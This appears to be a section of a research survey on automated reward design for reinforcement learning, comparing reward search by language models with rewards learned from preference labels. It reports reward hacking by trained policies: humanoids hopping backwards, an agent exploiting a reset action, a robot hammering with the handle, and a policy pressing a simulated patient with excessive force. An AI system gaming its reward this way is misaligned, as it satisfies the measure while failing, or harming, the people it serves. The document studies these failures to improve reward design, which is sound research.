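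Other searches work directly on judge prompts. *PromptOps* (2026) describes several, including HPSS, which breaks a prompt into parts such as the criteria, the scoring scale and the order of the components, then evolves combinations of them. GEPA has a language model reflect on a prompt's results before rewriting it. It considers trade-offs between candidates when choosing among them, so a prompt with an unusual strength can be kept even if its average score is mediocre. Prompt Duel Optimizer needs no labels because a language model compares the prompts, but its choices are only as good as that model's judgment.

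Some developers change the rubric during training as the policy's mistakes change. *MetaRubric* (2026) holds the rubric fixed for one stage of training, then gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous wording. This directs training towards the policy's weaknesses, but a policy can also fail a criterion because the criterion is wrong. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tries to separate these cases. It relies on one model to judge from graded answers whether the policy failed a fair task or the task or rubric was at fault. Another model rewrites the instructions for producing future tasks and rubrics.

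*EvoLM* (2026) trains one language model to write both answers and rubrics. The model builds pairs of better and worse answers from its own outputs, and a rubric gets a higher reward the more it widens the judge's score gap in favour of the better answer. This encourages specific criteria, since a judge using a vague rubric gives both answers similar scores. But a rubric can also widen the gap by rewarding an irrelevant difference, such as length, and if the pairs are labelled the wrong way round, the rubrics that most strongly favour the worse answers get the highest reward.

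## How searched rewards compare with rewards learned from labels

Searching for a reward function still requires labels, because somebody has to specify the outcome measure used as the fitness function. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, this measure is a short program that checks at every step whether the arm has, for example, pressed the button or opened the drawer.

Other rules are harder to write. Assistax is a set of simulated tasks in which robots help patients, for example by scratching an itch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* defines its own success measure for these tasks as the share of time steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a condition. Someone had to decide which forces are acceptable, a judgment that would otherwise have had to come from preference labels.

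If the rule leaves something out, the search can favour rewards that score well without accounting for it. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that has to hammer in a nail. Its reward has one part for the hammering action and one for the position of the nail. A fitness function that measures only task completion favours rewards that weight the nail's position heavily, and the robot may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

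In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, a language model defines the performance measures, but a person still describes in prose what counts as success, and the model fills in whatever that description leaves open.

### Replacing the success measure with a judge

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that can be used to test how much the success measure matters. BIRD runs published search methods in one shared program, so that differences in code or training don't distort the comparison. The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. All but one method trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

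REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. REvolve was designed to use human preferences, but in these runs it ranked candidates by the simulator's reference reward, which the language model never receives, or by the success check on Meta-World. Its good result is therefore not evidence about human preferences.

Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped: using task success as the fitness function, keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, summarising the feedback, and giving the language model its last four turns as context.

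They then built two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-U uses a vision-language judge's ratings, as RDA does, and ERA-S uses the reference reward. In a pooled ranking of all the methods, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the remaining 20 tasks, ERA-U had the highest on three, and the two tied on one. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U also beat REvolve, so those two were probably close. On these tasks, a judge could evidently replace much of what the success measure contributes.

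But the researchers used the success measure to choose ERA-U's settings. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, compared them by benchmark score, and stopped at one that beat its starting point, RDA, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. ERA-U receives no benchmark scores while it runs, but a developer without a success measure could not have chosen its settings this way. The settings did carry over to other tasks, as ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second when the researchers left out all seven tasks they had used during development.

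ERA-S also had an advantage on the ten Meta-World tasks, because the measure used to rank its candidates is also the benchmark's final score. The comparison on those tasks therefore shows how well a judge can stand in for a particular test, not which method produces better behaviour.

### Policies that scored well and behaved badly

Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies to check whether the benchmark scores matched what people wanted. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected) without knowing which method had produced each clip. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

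| Tasks | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax (helping patients) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | almost all at the minimum |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters gave more credit for completion than the benchmark did (an average of 0.45 against 0.24). A video often doesn't show whether the tool is touching the patient, so the benchmark is probably more accurate there. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave less credit than the benchmark (0.10 against 0.33), because the robots earned reward for movements that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

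Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two handwritten policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned about as much, so the reference reward is itself flawed, not only the search. On Assistax, one policy scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

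The study was small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed more on completion (0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). The Assistax correlation for completion is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. Still, a few raters are enough to identify an obvious failure, such as hopping backwards instead of walking.

The vision-language judge's completion ratings were least accurate on high-scoring policies, where they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people's ratings. On low-scoring policies, the judge was about as close to the benchmark as people were. The benchmark score isn't always right, but the gap suggests that a judge is least useful late in a search, when most of the candidates are good. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips.

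### How much information the search receives

A search can find a good reward after training a few dozen policies. A short calculation, not taken from these papers, suggests that picking the winners supplies little of the information needed to find it. Picking the best of eight candidates conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so five rounds convey at most 15 bits. Comparing two outputs conveys at most 1 bit about which is better, and only about 0.19 bits if the labeller is right 75% of the time. The five choices therefore convey at most as much information as about 80 such labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

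The limit of 3 bits applies only to the choice. Eureka also gives the language model success rates and training statistics, which can contain much more information.

Much of the remaining information comes from the language model's earlier training. BIRD measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same behaviour, and random rewards scored about 0.65 on Meta-World. The rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD stayed at about 0.2 over the five rounds, moving slightly further from the reference. The language model therefore wrote a reward close to the reference on its first attempt, before any feedback. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of the reward's parts.

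The model's training data presumably covers physics, robots and how to write reward functions, and may include these reference rewards, since the benchmarks are public. A search on an unfamiliar task could easily need more rounds, or fail. Learned reward models benefit similarly from pretraining, so for both methods the label count leaves out some of the information they rely on.

### What the extra training costs and buys

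Search replaces much of the labelling work with policy training. In BIRD, a search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Search can take far longer outside simple simulators. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) searched for rewards to train drivers in a realistic racing game. Fully training one driver takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search gave each candidate reward a fifth of that training, but a search with 20 candidates would still take about 40 days on one such set of machines.

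When a simulator takes little compute to run, searching for a reward can take less time and money than learning one. Ni and colleagues compared Eureka with RL-VLM-F, which fits a reward model to a vision-language model's preference labels. Across ten simulated tasks, Eureka averaged 1.9 hours and 3 cents in model fees, while RL-VLM-F averaged 6.7 hours and 79 cents. Eureka also succeeded more often on the seven Meta-World tasks (75.5% versus 56.8%), even though it had only 20 candidate rewards per task instead of its usual 80.

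We can't learn much about human labels from that comparison, because the model's labels were poor. When Ni and colleagues tested the model on pairs of images, it chose the image that showed the task closer to completion 42% of the time, chose the other 16% of the time, and gave no preference for the rest.

The extra training does test each reward directly. *EvoLM* reports that one reward model trained the weakest policy in the paper's comparison despite excellent scores on preference benchmarks, including 86.4% on RewardBench 2. A search that trained a policy on each candidate would have found the problem, provided that its fitness function measured what the developer wanted.

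### Transfer to a new task

A reward that wins a search is known to work only under the conditions of that search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested searched rewards under other conditions, in small grid worlds where an agent finds keys and opens doors. Metoyer published the protocol and planned tests before starting the search, which makes the results more trustworthy, but they come from a single author and one simple family of tasks.

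Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs. It relieves them by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. If h is the current level of a need and w is its weight, the agent's overall drive is

V = sum of w h²,

and the agent earns the fall in V at each step, on top of the reward for solving the task. The search sets three numbers for each need: its weight, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it returns.

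Metoyer tried 240 candidates, half of them random and half from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts its sampling towards the candidates that have done best. Training each candidate three times on each of two tasks took 1,440 runs, and retesting the best three from each method took another 120. Fitness was the average success rate during training.

The search scores were misleading. The three CMA-ES finalists averaged 0.69 during the search but 0.56 in the retest, while the random finalists rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Choosing winners by noisy scores would explain the fall but not the rise, which may come from the different random seeds in the retest.

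Random search may have kept up because the problem was easy. Metoyer suggests that only four yes-or-no choices mattered much, such as whether picking things up earns a positive reward. In terms of the earlier calculation, the search had to find about 4 bits. One random candidate in 16 would get all four choices right, so 120 tries were plenty.

Metoyer then trained agents on a third task, which the search had never used.

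| Added reward | Average success rate during training | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly transferred, but a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier paper did much better. On this task, the hand-designed reward counted only the events known to matter, which were picking up a key and opening the locked door. On one of the two search tasks, where it had no such information, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.35 for the CMA-ES reward. A little knowledge of the task may therefore have helped more than the whole search, although the hand-designed reward also differed in how its needs returned.

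### An exploit the search never met

In a final test, Metoyer retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward after adding an action that resets every need to zero. All needs start at 0.5, so using this action on the first step gives a reward of 0.25 times the sum of the weights. With the CMA-ES weights, this is 0.64, the maximum for an episode. Picking up the key and opening the door then no longer reduce any need, so the added reward stops guiding the agent towards either action.

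Average success during training fell from 0.829 without the reset action to 0.136 with it, below the 0.286 that agents reached on the same task with no added reward. Meanwhile, the average reward from the four needs rose from 0.59 to 0.64 per episode, so this is a clear case of reward hacking.

Policies over-optimise learned reward models in a similar way. Search partly protects against this by dropping the rewards that lead to low fitness. But it can reject an exploit only if the exploit is possible during the search and lowers the fitness score. The reset action wasn't possible during Metoyer's search, and hitting a nail with the handle doesn't lower a fitness score based on the nail. Metoyer recommends that developers add any exploits they can anticipate to the search environments.

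Because this reward was easy to read, Metoyer was able to calculate the 0.64 from four weights and predict the collapse before running the test. Nobody can do the same with the billions of weights in a typical reward model. But reading a reward helps less against exploits nobody has thought of. HumanoidBench's reward for walking is a short formula for posture, speed and effort, and its designers presumably didn't expect it to reward hopping backwards.

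*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* checked one of its searched rewards for a suspected exploit in which the policy pads answers with extra lines. Correct answers contained more reasoning steps and denser arithmetic than incorrect ones, which is the opposite of what padding would suggest. This is only weak evidence against padding, because a policy could pad correct and incorrect answers alike.

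### Fitting reward programs to preferences

Some methods, including the original REvolve, combine the two approaches by keeping the reward as a program but using preferences instead of a success measure. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds people's feedback on videos of trained policies to the language model's prompt to generate better rewards. The paper reports that, in tests with simulated preferences, this was orders of magnitude more efficient than the usual way of learning a reward from preferences.

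Ma and colleagues had no fitness function for their racing drivers because their goal included good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a formula. In each round, a language model writes ten rewards, and the system trains drivers on five of them. A vision-language model compares every pair of drivers, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the drivers from these comparisons. A researcher then writes feedback on the top-ranked driver for the next round.

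The human feedback seems to have mattered more than the search. The full system kept within limits on collisions and leaving the track in all ten of its runs. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three of ten runs did. When a person gave feedback but the system tried only one reward per round, eight did. The search did help to produce fast drivers: three of the full system's ten beat GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman driver, compared with one of ten for each of the other versions. (The limits on collisions and leaving the track are themselves outcome measures, which the researchers had to set in order to test a system designed to work without any.)

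The vision-language model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). When given only the video, it agreed on only 63%, so it relied heavily on the numerical record of each drive. A developer who uses such a judge should give it the underlying data as well as the pictures.

Preferences can also help avoid some training runs. Before training, the racing system checks how closely each new reward's ranking of recorded drives matches the judge's, and discards the rewards that agree least. This check takes little compute, but it needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing. Each search collected at most 40, so the check probably contributed little to the results.

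Ni and colleagues rely entirely on this kind of check. Their method, CoRe, chooses the reward program that agrees with the most preference labels, without training a separate policy for each candidate. It then adds the output of a neural network that is trained on the same labels and meant to capture what the program misses. On the seven Meta-World tasks, policies trained with the program alone succeeded 83% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the network alone and 99% for the two together. CoRe used 500 labels from a vision-language model on these tasks, while RL-VLM-F used 5,000. People still chose the camera angle and made the robot arm invisible in the images, so that the network would focus on the objects.

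These results are excellent, though each comes from only three runs per task. They also don't show that CoRe solves the hammer problem, because the main tests measure success rates, and a robot that drives in the nail with the handle apparently counts as successful.

Preferences can adjust the numbers inside a reward program as well as choose between programs. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), a language model writes the reward, and the method changes the reward's parameters when the reward's ranking of the robot's attempts disagrees with the language model's. R*, one of the six methods in the BIRD comparison, fits the numbers with a Bradley–Terry loss. For policies that learn from recorded behaviour, *PROF* (2025) ranks whole programs by preference and then refines the best one.

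Tuning the weights makes sense because language models tend to write rewards with similar parts. In the racing experiments, once the researchers had tuned the generated rewards' weights, the rewards became almost perfectly correlated with one of the best. A program with ten weights should also need far fewer comparisons than a large network, because the error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved grows with the number of features. However, tuning the weights can't make a program reward a quality it doesn't measure.

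### When each approach fits

Search works best when a developer has a fast simulator and a success test that takes little compute and is hard to pass without doing the task. Button pressing is a good example because the simulator directly records whether the button went down. The developer should still watch the winning policy and retest it on fresh runs, since the search score is probably too high.

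Learning a reward from labels makes more sense than searching for one when people can recognise a good output, such as tactful advice, but nobody can simulate its effects or write a test for it. Searching would require training many policies and then having people compare their answers. It would usually take fewer resources to have people compare answers from one policy and fit a reward model to their choices.

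Fitting a program to preferences suits tasks like fair racing. The game already records speed, position and contact as numbers, so people mainly have to supply how much each should count. If people can't judge the results and no program can test them, a developer can still run a search with a model as the judge, but can't tell whether the winner is good.
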